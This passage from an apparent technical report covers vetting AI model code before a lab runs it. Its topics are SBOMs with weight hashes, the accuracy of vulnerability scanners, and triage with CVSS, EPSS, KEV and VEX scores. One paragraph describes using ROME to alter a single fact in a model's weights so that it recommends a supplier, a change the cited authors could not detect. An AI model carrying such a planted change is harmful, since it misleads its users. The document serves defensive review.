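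| Infrastructure | 2 | Software frameworks, link to a hardware list | Software in the image |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certificates, links to vulnerability data | Certificates and links |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness, uptime | Robustness, by repeating the tests |

Model hashes are the most useful addition for a pre-run review. A reviewer can hash a downloaded weight file in a few minutes and compare the result with the listed hash. If the two match, the reviewer has the same file as the SBOM's author. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group leaves open whether the hash should cover the weights, the model file or other related files. Large models often come in dozens of weight files, so the reviewer should ask for a hash of each one. The reviewer can also easily confirm the parameter count and architecture from the configuration and the header of a safetensors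 file.

Claims about a model's origin are harder to verify. The guidance asks for the model's lineage, such as the earlier model that its producer trained further to create it. Grác and Ukrop, in *Unpacking AI's black box*, suggest comparing the model's weights with those of the stated parent. Further training should change the later layers most, so large differences in the early layers are a warning sign. The comparison requires access to the parent's weights and is not conclusive, since some training methods change every layer.

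The guidance suggests linking to documentation of training methods, such as a model card (a short description that the producer publishes with a model). The reviewer can read that page but can't confirm it without repeating the training, and the producer can edit it later without invalidating the signature on the SBOM. Dataset entries are also hard to verify. If a dataset is public, a reviewer can check that a copy matches the listed hash, but not that the producer trained the model on it. If it is private, the reviewer has to trust the producer's entries on provenance and sensitivity. Grác and Ukrop, who work on AI security at Red Hat, conclude that most users can't check whether such a list matches what they received.

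Grác and Ukrop give the example of ROME, a method that changes a single fact in a language model by altering relatively few of its weights. Its inventors demonstrated it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Someone could use it to make a model recommend a particular supplier, and Grác and Ukrop knew of no way to detect such a change. If someone made the change before the author computed the hash, the hash in the SBOM would match the altered file.

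A more immediate gap for the risks of running model code is that none of the guidance's 50 elements is specifically for the Python files in a repository that run during loading. An author could list these files among the system's components or the model's dependencies, but could also omit them and still fill in every element. A laboratory that wants them in the inventory has to ask for them explicitly.

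The guidance is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The G7 group writes that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient on its own and must be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. It makes sense for a laboratory to require hashes of all weight files now and to treat the training and dataset entries as useful background that has no bearing on whether the code is safe to run.

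Converting a weight file changes its hash, so the converted file needs its own entry in the SBOM. In the invented example, the publisher supplies an SBOM for AI with a hash for each weight file, including the old pickle checkpoint. The laboratory had converted that checkpoint to safetensors, and the new file's hash is not in the publisher's list. The reviewer therefore hashes the original download, finds that it matches, and adds the converted file as a separate component, with the laboratory as its producer and the original as its source.

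## Vulnerability scanning and its errors

A vulnerability scanner compares the components in an image or an SBOM with advisories, which are notices that describe a flaw and the versions it affects. Its results depend on names and version numbers because it does not run the software or read its code.

### How a scanner matches packages with flaws

A vulnerability scanner starts by reading the records that package managers leave in an image. Debian lists installed packages in `/var/lib/dpkg/status`. Alpine, a small Linux distribution popular for containers, uses `/lib/apk/db/installed`, and pip leaves a metadata folder for each Python package. The scanner builds an identifier, such as a package URL, from each record. It then checks the package's version against the affected ranges in its advisories, usually in a local copy of the databases. It reports each match as a finding, which pairs one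 package with one vulnerability.

*The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (Benedetti, Cofano et al., 2024) shows such a match from Grype. The SBOM lists requests, a Python package for fetching web pages, as `pkg:pypi/requests@2.31.0`. An advisory on GitHub covers every version before 2.32.0, so Grype reports the package under CVE-2024-35195, rates the flaw as medium and lists 2.32.0 as the fixed version. It does not test whether the flaw is there. If the SBOM had misspelled the name, Grype would have reported nothing, just as it does for a package with no known flaws.

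A scanner can also fail before it reads any records. When Kapelinski and colleagues ran six scanners on their Docker Hub images, Trivy scanned 79.9% without an error, while the other five scanned 94.6% to 98.8%. Four in five of Trivy's error messages were about a lock on its local cache, so running many scans at once may have caused them. A laboratory that runs scans in parallel could have the same problem, so its scripts should not count a failed scan as a clean one.

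### Version strings and package names in Linux distributions

Linux distributions number their packages in their own way. In *SBOMproof*, Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues (2025) give the example of Debian's `passwd` package, version `1:4.13+dfsg1-1+b1`. The original project, which developers call upstream, released version 4.13, and Debian added the rest. The `1:` is an epoch, a counter that Debian raises when a project's numbering would otherwise appear to go backwards. The `dfsg1` means Debian removed files that did not meet its licence rules, the `-1` is Debian's own revision, and `+b1` marks a rebuild from the same source.

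To compare two Debian package versions, a scanner has to follow Debian's sorting rules. A tilde, for example, sorts before the end of the string, so `1.3~deb12u1` is older than `1.3`. A scanner that gets this wrong can report a fixed package as vulnerable or miss a vulnerable one. Bufalino and colleagues found that tools regularly missed vulnerabilities in Debian packages whose versions mix numbers and letters, and they suspect that the tools parse and sort these versions incorrectly.

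Backported fixes, like those in Ubuntu's OpenSSL package, cause false positives. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Debian 9's OpenSSL package, `1.1.0l-1~deb9u11`, has fixes for 25 CVEs that came after the upstream release. A scanner that ignores Debian's revision could report all 25.

Package names also cause errors. Debian often builds several installable packages, called binary packages, from one source package. The source package `shadow` produces `passwd`, `login` and `uidmap`. Debian's security tracker, its public database of flaws in its packages, lists vulnerabilities under the source name, so a scanner that looks up only `passwd` finds nothing. A scanner that looks up `shadow` may flag all three packages even if only one has the flaw. Some tools also record the wrong source name, as Amazon's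 did when it gave the source of `libelf1` as `libelf1` instead of `elfutils`.

The scanner also needs the distribution's release. CVE-2023-29383 affects `shadow` in Debian 11 but not in Debian 12, and Microsoft's identifiers do not include the release.

### Six vendors' tools on the same images

Bufalino and colleagues, some of whom also ran the ORCA tests, measured how much these problems matter for operating system packages. They took the 20 most popular Docker Hub images that come in both a Debian and an Alpine version, using the last release of each from 2024. They used the package managers' records to determine which packages were installed, and the two distributions' security trackers to determine which CVEs applied. To avoid penalising tools for slow database updates, they counted only CVEs assigned by the end of 2024. The table shows how many distinct CVEs each vendor's tools found,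 excluding kernel packages because containers use the host's kernel.

| Vendor and tools | Debian: found, of 261 | Debian: false alarms | Alpine: found, of 78 | Alpine: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchore (Syft and Grype) | 261 | 2 | 19 | 32 |
| Google (Artifact Analysis) | 261 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Trivy | 261 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Docker (Scout) | 198 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Amazon (Inspector) | 63 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
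| Microsoft (sbom-tool and Defender for Cloud) | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The Debian results differ mainly because of the identifiers. Amazon's and Microsoft's tools recorded wrong or incomplete package information, so most lookups failed. Docker Scout treated some packages as unaffected when Debian considered them vulnerable but not in urgent need of an update.

The three perfect scores show that the tools applied Debian's tracker correctly, but they don't show whether the tools missed flaws that the tracker lacks. The researchers used the tracker as the correct answer, and scanners such as Trivy and Grype take much of their data from the distributions. The tools did slightly worse when the researchers tested all 63,461 packages in Debian 12. In that test, Trivy and Google found 97% of the CVEs, Grype 89%, Docker Scout 49%, Amazon 7% and Microsoft less than 1%.

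On the Alpine images, no tool had a recall (the share of real vulnerabilities that it finds) above about 24%. Grype had the highest, but 32 of the 51 CVEs it reported were false alarms. The researchers trace the misses to a database that Alpine publishes and many tools rely on. It lists a package only after someone has confirmed that a CVE affects it, so it omits potentially vulnerable packages that nobody has tested. For example, Alpine's tracker listed no CVEs for the download program wget 1.24.5 in Alpine 3.20, while Debian's tracker listed two for its own wget package. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be harmless, since nobody had confirmed those flaws. Recall was much higher on the full set of Alpine 3.19 packages, between 77% and 81%.

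The Alpine images had about a fifth as many packages as the Debian ones, often in newer versions, and both are advantages. But part of the gap in reported CVEs comes from flaws that scanners overlook, so a reviewer should not assume that an Alpine image is as much safer as its shorter report suggests.

The study has several limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covered only Debian and Alpine, SBOMs in the SPDX format, and flaws with a CVE number. It also left out the CVEs of 2025, so the full Debian set had few vulnerable packages, and the researchers caution that the accuracy figures may not be representative. The tools tested are now old. The researchers list Syft and Grype 0.77.0, Trivy 0.50.2, Docker Scout 1.11.0 and sbom-tool 2.2.9, and give no versions for the cloud services. Trivy had reached at least version 0.69.1 by March 2026. The study is strong evidence that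 scanners can miss most of the known flaws in an image, but the ranking of the products may well have changed.

### SBOM confusion

A laboratory may receive an SBOM made with one vendor's tool and scan it with another's. Bufalino and colleagues tried such combinations on the 20 Debian images. Many found no vulnerabilities, and mismatched tools always found fewer than matching ones. The researchers call this problem SBOM confusion, and it can occur without an attacker when two tools use the same format differently.

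Package URLs are supposed to prevent this, but none of the tools followed the specification completely. Amazon's, for instance, labelled Debian packages `dpkg` instead of `deb`. Some scanners also rely on fields that the SBOM standard does not require, so they can fail on an SBOM that satisfies it. Trivy took the source package's name and version from an optional text field, and found no vulnerabilities unless an extra entry named the operating system. Docker Scout could not read an SBOM if its packages lacked an optional field for their purpose.

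The researchers wrote a converter, sbomvert, that rewrites one tool's SBOM for another tool's scanner. With it, many combinations of SBOM tool and scanner found nearly as many CVEs as the original pair. It helped little with SBOMs from Microsoft's tool, which do not record the Linux distribution.

These findings weaken an inference encouraged by the guidance from CISA and its partners, that a flaw in a component missing from the SBOM does not affect the recipient. The inference requires a complete SBOM that uses the same component names as the advisory. A reviewer who reads about a flaw in `shadow` and searches the SBOM for that word may find nothing, even though the SBOM lists `passwd` and `login`. Because of SBOM confusion, a scanner may also miss a vulnerable component that the SBOM lists under the right name. The same guidance lists the matching of SBOMs with advisories as an area that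 needs further work. Until matching improves, a component's absence from the SBOM is a good reason to look elsewhere first, but not to rule out the flaw.

### Python packages

The operating system results don't transfer directly to Python packages, which make up much of research model code. Benedetti and colleagues generated SBOMs for 1,000 PyPI packages with each of five tools. They scanned the SBOMs with Grype and compared its findings with those of pip-audit, a scanner for Python packages, on an installed copy. Average recall ranged from 8% to 21%. The SBOM tools read the projects' source folders, and on average 75% of the dependencies they listed were not part of the installed software. In total, Grype missed between 5 and 29 vulnerabilities with each tool's SBOMs, but raised between 449 and 2,793 false alarms.

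The paper concludes that developers who rely on such tools miss most of the actual vulnerabilities, but the totals suggest a milder reading. Recall is averaged over projects, and a project whose only vulnerability goes unreported counts as 0%, so a handful of misses can pull the average down sharply. False alarms were far more common than misses. The best results came from the researchers' own extension of pip, which uses pip's method of choosing versions and had an average recall of 80%. The comparison favours this extension because pip also installed the copies used as the correct answer. Still, the advice to list what pip actually installs is sound.

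Developers can record the exact versions of their dependencies in a lock file. In a study of 2,414 repositories, *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) found that SBOM tools produce accurate and consistent lists of dependencies when they read lock files. The Python package manager Poetry creates these files, but Zhou and colleagues class pip as a manager that does not. Research repositories often have only a plain list of requirements, sometimes under an unusual name. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* mentions projects that call the file "install.txt", which can prevent tools from extracting the dependencies.

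Zhou and colleagues judged 92% of the findings in a hand-checked sample to be false positives even when the SBOMs were accurate, mostly because the program never calls the vulnerable code. In those cases the scanner had matched the version correctly, so the figure reflects how much the findings matter and is not comparable with the false alarms in the other studies.

Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) tested the matching step alone in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*. They gave five scanners and advisory services the exact names and versions of packages from four registries, and checked the results against 1,000 entries from the OSV database. Snyk, a commercial scanner, found 95% of the PyPI entries and Trivy 94%. GitHub's advisory database found 86%, the OSS Index service 78% and the open-source platform Dependency-Track 69%. These conditions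 are favourable, because a real scanner first has to identify the packages. Tools that use OSV's data, such as Trivy, also have an advantage because the test treats OSV as correct.

Vulnerability databases have gaps. *PyPitfall* (2025) collected 67 CVEs in Python packages by searching two general databases for the phrase "Python library". The Python community's own advisory database lacked 26 of them. The search phrase may have turned up unusually obscure packages, so the real gap could be smaller. But pip-audit uses the Python database by default, so a test that treats pip-audit's output as ground truth will miss the flaws that database lacks.

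Python packages can also contain compiled libraries that scanners miss. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages bundle such libraries, and that 28% of packages depend on one of these directly or indirectly. Pillow, a widely used image package, contains a copy of the font library FreeType, which a scanner misses if it reads only package records. Versions of Pillow up to 11.1.0 include a copy of FreeType with the vulnerability CVE-2025-27363, and 3,424 packages require one of those versions.

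Tools that do examine bundled libraries often misidentify their origin. Many of the copies come from a Linux distribution that has already backported the fixes. The researchers tested four existing tools on 217 bundled files, and at most 33% of the CVEs reported by any one tool applied to the files. Their own tool, PyXSieve, hashes the parts of a library that packaging leaves unchanged and looks up the hash in a database of historical Linux packages. It made no false reports and found 99.5% of the CVEs. However, the researchers used the same hash method to establish the origin of 188 of the 217 files, so these results partly test the method against itself. They also checked by hand 97 libraries that the hash method could not identify, and PyXSieve had the right version for all of them.

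Since September 2025, auditwheel, a tool that copies libraries into Python packages, has been able to add an SBOM listing the copied libraries. The SBOM covers only libraries from Linux distributions, not those that the developers compiled themselves, and older packages have none.

### What a clean report is worth

How much a report without findings should reassure a reviewer depends on the scanner's recall and the number of known vulnerabilities in the image. If an image has *n* known vulnerabilities and the scanner detects each independently with probability *r*, the probability of a report without findings is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At the 24% recall from the Alpine test, this is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%, for an image with ten vulnerabilities and 76% for an image with one.

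A reviewer cannot tell how informative a clean report is without knowing the scanner's recall on that kind of image. Suppose the reviewer thinks that half of all similar images have exactly one known vulnerability and the other half have none. A clean report lowers the probability that this image has one from 50% to about 43% if recall is 24%, and to about 6% if recall is 94%.

Misses are probably not independent, because they tend to have a common cause. If a scanner doesn't recognise the Linux distribution, it can miss every vulnerability in the system packages. If its database lacks a package, it misses all of that package's flaws. In the extreme case, where the scanner detects either all ten vulnerabilities or none, the chance of a clean report is 76% instead of 6%. The true figure for an image with ten vulnerabilities probably lies between the two, so a reviewer can't assume that a badly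 flawed image would have produced at least one finding.

A second scanner helps only if it finds entries that the first one misses. Mandl and colleagues published how often each tool found an entry that another had missed, which is enough to calculate how many of the 1,000 entries both tools in a pair missed. The last column shows how many both would have missed if their misses were independent.

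| Pair of tools | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's database and Snyk | 1 | 5 |
| Trivy and Snyk | 3 | 4 |
| Trivy and GitHub's database | 4 | 2 |
| Trivy and Dependency-Track | 23 | 4 |
| Trivy and OSS Index | 33 | 15 |

Trivy alone missed 39 of the 1,000 entries. Adding Snyk would leave 3 of these undetected, while adding Dependency-Track would leave 23, although the two have nearly the same overall recall (90% and 91%). How many of Trivy's misses a second tool catches therefore matters more than its overall recall. These numbers are rough because the entries concern only 189 distinct CVEs, so a single gap in a database can account for several misses. The entries also cover packages from four programming ecosystems, not only Python.

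### Scanning for a pre-run review

The laboratory should scan the image itself, not only an SBOM that came with it, because the scanner can then read the package records directly. If the laboratory keeps an SBOM to check against new advisories later, it should make the SBOM with a tool that the scanner's vendor supports, such as Syft for Grype.

Two scanners with different sources of advisories are better than one. Reddypalle and colleagues cite a comparison in which nine tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application, and which advised against relying on any single scanner. *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories* (2025) describes some organisations that count only what both scanners report, which reduces false alarms, and others that count everything either reports. Counting everything is safer for a pre-run review, since a reviewer can dismiss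 a false alarm but cannot assess an unreported flaw. The extra machine time is small. Kapelinski and colleagues ran all six of their scanners in a median of 117 seconds per image. Most of the extra work is sorting the results by hand.

A scan needs a control, as the runtime tests do. The laboratory can add packages with known flaws, such as requests 2.31.0 and an outdated system package, to a copy of the image and check that the scanner reports them. It should also compare the number of packages the scanner recognised with the number in the SBOM. These checks would catch a scan that failed silently or misread the distribution, but not a gap in the advisories for a particular package.

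A scan record should include the image digest, each scanner's version, the date of its vulnerability database, the number of packages it recognised and any errors. The database date matters even over short periods. When Mandl and colleagues later rebuilt their reference data, the number of entries was the same, but some entries and several tools' results had changed. Without that date, a reader cannot tell whether a scanner missed a flaw or ran before anyone had published it.

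In the invented example, the laboratory first gives the SBOM from its build to a scanner from a different vendor, which reports 31 findings, all in Python packages. When the same scanner reads the run image directly, it reports 141 findings because it can now identify the Linux distribution. A second scanner reports 96, of which 57 match the first scanner's. Together they report 180 findings but only 74 distinct CVEs, since the first scanner repeats a CVE for every binary package from the same source. Only one scanner reports CVE-2026-5241 in Transformers 5.4.0, and databases differ on which versions this CVE affects. Both scanners recognise all 230 components and detect the two outdated packages that the laboratory planted in a copy of the image. The reviewer records the scanner versions and database dates and still has to sort through the findings.

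## Judging which vulnerabilities matter

The 180 findings in the invented example are far too many to investigate individually before a single run. Reviewers can sort findings using five kinds of evidence, each of which measures something different.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score, 0 to 10 | Severity: how much damage an attack could do and how easy it is | The software's maker or another CVE authority, sometimes NIST |
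| EPSS score, 0% to 100% | Probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security response teams |
| KEV catalogue | Whether attackers have already used the flaw | CISA |
| VEX statement | Whether the flaw affects one particular product | Usually the product's supplier |
| Reachability | Whether an attacker can get at the vulnerable code in this program | The reviewer, often with a tool that traces the code |

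Attackers may never exploit a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and even a flaw that criminals exploit every day may not affect a program that never loads the vulnerable code.

### Severity

To score a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst rates it on a fixed list of metrics. In version 4.0, specified in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), these cover whether an attacker can work over a network or needs access to the machine, and whether the attack requires special conditions, existing privileges or help from a user. The analyst also rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The ratings combine into a base score, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. Flaws that attackers can exploit from further away score higher, because FIRST assumes that more people could exploit them.

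The CVSS base score assumes a reasonable worst case and is the same at every site. FIRST wants the software's users to adjust it for whether working attack code exists and for their own protections, but databases typically publish only the base score. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

Analysts often rate the same flaw differently. In a follow-up to a survey of CVSS users, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) found that 68% of 59 participants gave severity ratings that differed from their own earlier ones. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the scores assigned by CVE authorities with those in the NVD, which NIST runs. For 73% of the 266 authorities, the median CVE differed from the NVD's version on at least one of eight metrics. The two sides mostly disagreed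 about how complex the attack was, whether it needed a user's help and how much impact it had. Some disagreements were justified, because the two sides had different information or a different product in mind. The main dataset ends in January 2025, and agreement has improved since then.

### Probability of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to give every published CVE a new score each day. Its inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age and description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and published attack code. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a paper from NIST and CISA, explains that the model is trained on data from a few security companies that monitor their customers' networks, so an attack that none of them detects does not count. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* adds that the exploitation data do not show whether attacks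 succeeded, and that nobody should treat EPSS as a risk score.

Empirical Security, which trains and runs the EPSS model, measured version 4 on its own exploitation records. The company's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two rules for deciding what to fix.

| Rule | Share of CVEs to fix | Share of those exploited within 30 days | Share of all exploited CVEs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
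| Fix every CVE above an EPSS cut-off | 6% | 47% | About the same |

The first row implies that about 4% of the CVEs saw some exploitation in those 30 days. FIRST replaced EPSS version 4 with version 5 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, using a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security sells support for EPSS, and outsiders cannot repeat these tests because the exploitation records are not public.

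Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran an independent test with public data. They took 38,368 CVEs published between March and December 2025, reconstructed the scores each had 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% by CVSS and the top 5% by EPSS (version 4). Over the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of the CVEs to its KEV catalogue. The EPSS list included 16 of them and the CVSS list 5, while 21 were on neither. For CVEs from the first quarter of 2026, EPSS included 3 of 11 and CVSS 4, but 11 entries are too few to show which is better.

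The CVSS list was partly arbitrary. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of its 1,919 places went to CVEs tied at a score of 9.8, and a rule favouring earlier publication decided which of them were included. Even the best possible choice among the tied CVEs would have included only 9 of the 40. The test also excludes the 92 CVEs that CISA had listed before day 30, for which a forecast would have been most urgent.

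Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, are more critical of EPSS. They compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very little agreement, though some disagreement is expected because severity and probability are different quantities. They also found that fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they studied had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before CISA listed them, so a reviewer who looks only at scores above 50% will miss most of the flaws that attackers go on to use. But 50% is a high threshold for a rare event. Martinuz and Ceravolo give the example of CVE-2025-68613, which had an EPSS score of 3.5% a week after publication, enough to put it in the top 5% of CVEs. By day 30 its score was 63.8%, and CISA listed it in March 2026.

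### Observed exploitation

CISA started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021. According to Mell and Spring, an entry must have a CVE identifier and an available remedy, and be relevant to systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure. In December 2024 the catalogue held 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs. Empirical Security sees exploitation of around 12,000 CVEs every month. The gap comes partly from CISA's narrower scope and partly from EPSS data including attempts that may have failed.

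A KEV entry is therefore strong evidence that attackers can use a flaw, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that they can't, especially for packages used mainly by researchers, since these are less likely to meet the condition on government systems.

EPSS and KEV work best together. EPSS does not use past exploitation as an input, because its developers found that including it made the model worse at forecasting, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers already use. Mell and Spring advise against using EPSS alone and suggest setting the probability to 100% for anything in the KEV catalogue.

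Mell and Spring also propose a way to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw that is not in the catalogue. It multiplies the chances that nobody exploited the flaw in each past 30-day period, then subtracts the result from 1. For CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plug-in, no 30-day score exceeded 16%, but over 20 periods the estimate reached 70%. They acknowledge that the method's margin of error is unknown.

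### Effect on a product, and reachability

A VEX statement gives a product one of four statuses for a particular flaw: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that declares a product unaffected should give a reason. The standard reasons are that the component is absent, that the vulnerable code is absent, that the product never executes the code, that an attacker cannot control it, or that protections already in the product block the attack. Nobody seems to have measured how often these statements are wrong.

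For research software, a supplier's reason for saying that a vulnerability does not affect its product matters more than the status itself. If the vulnerable code is absent, it stays absent whatever the laboratory runs. But a claim that the product never executes the code depends on assumptions about how customers will use the product. A researcher's script may import the same library and call the function that the supplier considered unused.

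Reachability analysis addresses the same question for the laboratory's own program. A tool can trace which functions the program calls, and a reviewer can then check whether an outsider controls the data that reaches them. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest the savings can be large. But tracing can miss Python imports, so a "not reachable" result is more reliable for a short script than for a framework such as PyTorch.

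CVSS offers a standard way to record the outcome. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* shows how to adjust base scores for a particular deployment. The laboratory should keep the adjusted score next to the original so that another reviewer can see what the laboratory assumed.

### The vulnerability databases in late 2026

Much of this evidence depends on databases whose maintainers are struggling to keep up. NVD analysts used to "enrich" every CVE by adding a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST ended that practice on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). It now prioritises CVEs that meet certain criteria, such as inclusion in the KEV catalogue, and lists the rest without scheduling them for analysis. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. It moved backlogged CVEs from before 1 March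 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, although users can email to request analysis of a particular CVE.

NIST blames a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. It enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but more than twice that number of new CVEs had appeared by mid-November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes NIST computer scientist Harold Booth as saying that "our backlog keeps increasing too".

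The change affects laboratories in two main ways. Scanners that rely on the NVD's product lists can miss a CVE that nobody has enriched, though those that take Python advisories from GitHub or OSV should be less affected. Severity scores also now come mostly from whoever submitted the CVE, often the software's maker. When Martinuz and Ceravolo removed scores from sources other than the NVD, the number of later KEV entries that CVSS caught fell from 5 to 1 in the 2025 group and from 4 to 0 in the 2026 group.

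Thirty days after publication, 18% of the CVEs in the 2025 group and 8% in the 2026 group still had no usable score under CVSS version 3, the most widely used version. All of them had an EPSS score. A rule that blocks only "critical" findings would let unscored flaws through, whatever their severity.

Attackers often move faster than these databases. According to the same study, CISA listed 132 CVEs from the 2025 group within 210 days of publication, 70 of them within the first seven days. In the 2026 group, 27 of 44 were listed within seven days. Exploitation may have started earlier, because the listing date records only when CISA added the entry. A week-old scan can therefore miss many of the most urgent vulnerabilities. CISA (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the vulnerability, but gives no measurement.

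The number of vulnerabilities AI systems now find is also uncertain, because a CVE record need not show how someone discovered the flaw. Three sources give indirect evidence but no count. VulnCheck attributes most of the catalogue's growth to searches with AI. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that CISA also linked its new patching rules to the number of flaws that AI is uncovering. Empirical Security notes that Anthropic recommended EPSS to help security teams prepare for a surge.

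Google's count implies that the number of flaws exploited each month has risen by about two thirds since 2025, while the number of new CVEs each month has more than doubled. If both trends continue, a typical scan will report more flaws, but a smaller share of them will ever be exploited.

### Sorting the 180 findings

In the invented example, the reviewer first removes findings that don't need separate attention.

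| Step | Findings removed | Findings left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with both scanners' findings | | 180 |
| Merge repeats of a CVE across packages built from one source | 75 | 105 |
| Set aside findings on kernel header files | 45 | 60 |
| Set aside findings with a VEX "not affected" statement | 20 | 40 |

The 45 findings on header files cover only 14 distinct CVEs, because several packages contain copies of the same headers. The headers are harmless, but the reviewer can't delete the findings without checking the host's kernel, which may have the same flaws or others. The reviewer can't tell which from the header version, and so asks the administrator to check the host's kernel package against its distribution's security tracker.

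The reviewer also reads the reasons given in the 20 VEX statements. Twelve state that the vulnerable code is absent, and the other eight state that the product never executes it. A search of the five model files and the evaluation script finds no calls to the vulnerable functions, so the reviewer accepts all 20 statements for this run and records the reasons.

That leaves 40 different CVEs, one of which is in the KEV catalogue. To keep the arithmetic simple, the other 39 are each assumed to have an EPSS score of 0.5%, about an eighth of the average rate that Empirical Security's figures imply.

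FIRST explains how to combine such scores. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers exploit none of them is the product of the separate chances, and the chance that they exploit at least one is the remainder. For the 39 flaws this gives

1 − 0.995³⁹ ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

In FIRST's example, 100 flaws that each have a 5% chance of being exploited give a 99.4% chance that at least one will be. This is a good reason not to dismiss low scores one at a time.

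### Why 18% is not the risk of this run

The 18% is the estimated chance that at least one of the monitoring companies will record an attempt to exploit at least one of these flaws, anywhere in the world, in the next 30 days. The hypothetical evaluation takes six hours on one machine. Most attackers who try one of these flaws will never reach that machine, and those who do may fail.

The calculation also assumes that the flaws are exploited independently. Several of the 39 may be in the same library, and one published attack tool may include all of them. If attackers always exploited all 39 or none, the chance of at least one being exploited would be 0.5%. However the flaws are connected, it can't exceed 39 × 0.5%, or 19.5%. So even if every individual score is accurate, the chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 19.5%.

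The problem is clearest when the reviewer adds the flaw from the KEV catalogue. Following Mell and Spring, the reviewer would give that flaw a probability of 100%, which would raise the combined figure for the image to 100%, even though an attack on this run is not certain.

The risk could also be higher than 18%, because EPSS covers only catalogued flaws, not mistakes or malicious lines in the model's own code.

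The laboratory could still use the combined figure to choose between two versions of the image, if it used the same scanners and the same day's scores for both. For example, if updating a few packages removed 20 of the 39 flaws, the same formula would give 9% for the remaining 19.

### Attackers outside and code already inside

Whether a flaw matters in a particular run depends on where the attacker starts. Someone outside the cluster needs a way to send data to the vulnerable code. If the run has no network connection, they can hardly reach a flaw in a web server, however severe it is. But they can still exploit a flaw in a library that reads files if the run loads a dataset or weight file they have tampered with.

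Hostile model code already runs inside the container, so it gains almost nothing from a flaw in an ordinary Python library, which has the same rights it does. To gain more access, it needs a flaw in something more privileged, such as a program that always runs as root, the container runtime, the GPU driver or the host's kernel. Most of these are outside the image, so a scan of the image doesn't cover them.

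The usual measures tend to underrate flaws that require local access. CVSS scores them lower than otherwise identical flaws that can be exploited over a network. EPSS depends on what security companies can observe, and a network sensor is unlikely to detect an attack within one machine. Since version 4, EPSS data have also included malware activity and detections on individual machines, which has probably narrowed this gap.

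CISA's current rules for US federal agencies show the same bias. *BOD 26-04*, a binding directive issued on 10 June 2026, sets repair deadlines by four factors: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all 16 combinations. The table shows the eight for machines that outsiders cannot reach, as on most research clusters.

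| In the KEV catalogue | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial or total | Next major upgrade or rebuild |
| No | Yes | Partial or total | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial or total | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |

Under the first row, a flaw that lets a program take over its host can wait until the next upgrade if it is not in the KEV catalogue and attackers can't automate its use. That is reasonable for an office server, where an attacker first has to get in by some other route. Compliance Hub (2026) describes one such flaw, CVE-2015-3246, as useless to anyone who has not already reached the host. CISA added it to the catalogue in August 2026 and allowed two weeks to fix it, compared with three days for a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server. A laboratory that runs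 a stranger's code has already let that code onto the host, so it should fix such local flaws before the run, whatever the deadline in the table.

In the invented example, the flaw listed in the KEV catalogue is in a web server that came with another package. Attackers can automate attacks that exploit it and gain total control, so CISA's table would give it the shortest deadline. The evaluation never starts the server and runs without a network connection, so the flaw poses almost no risk to it. The laboratory updates the package anyway, because a fixed version exists and the change takes a few minutes.

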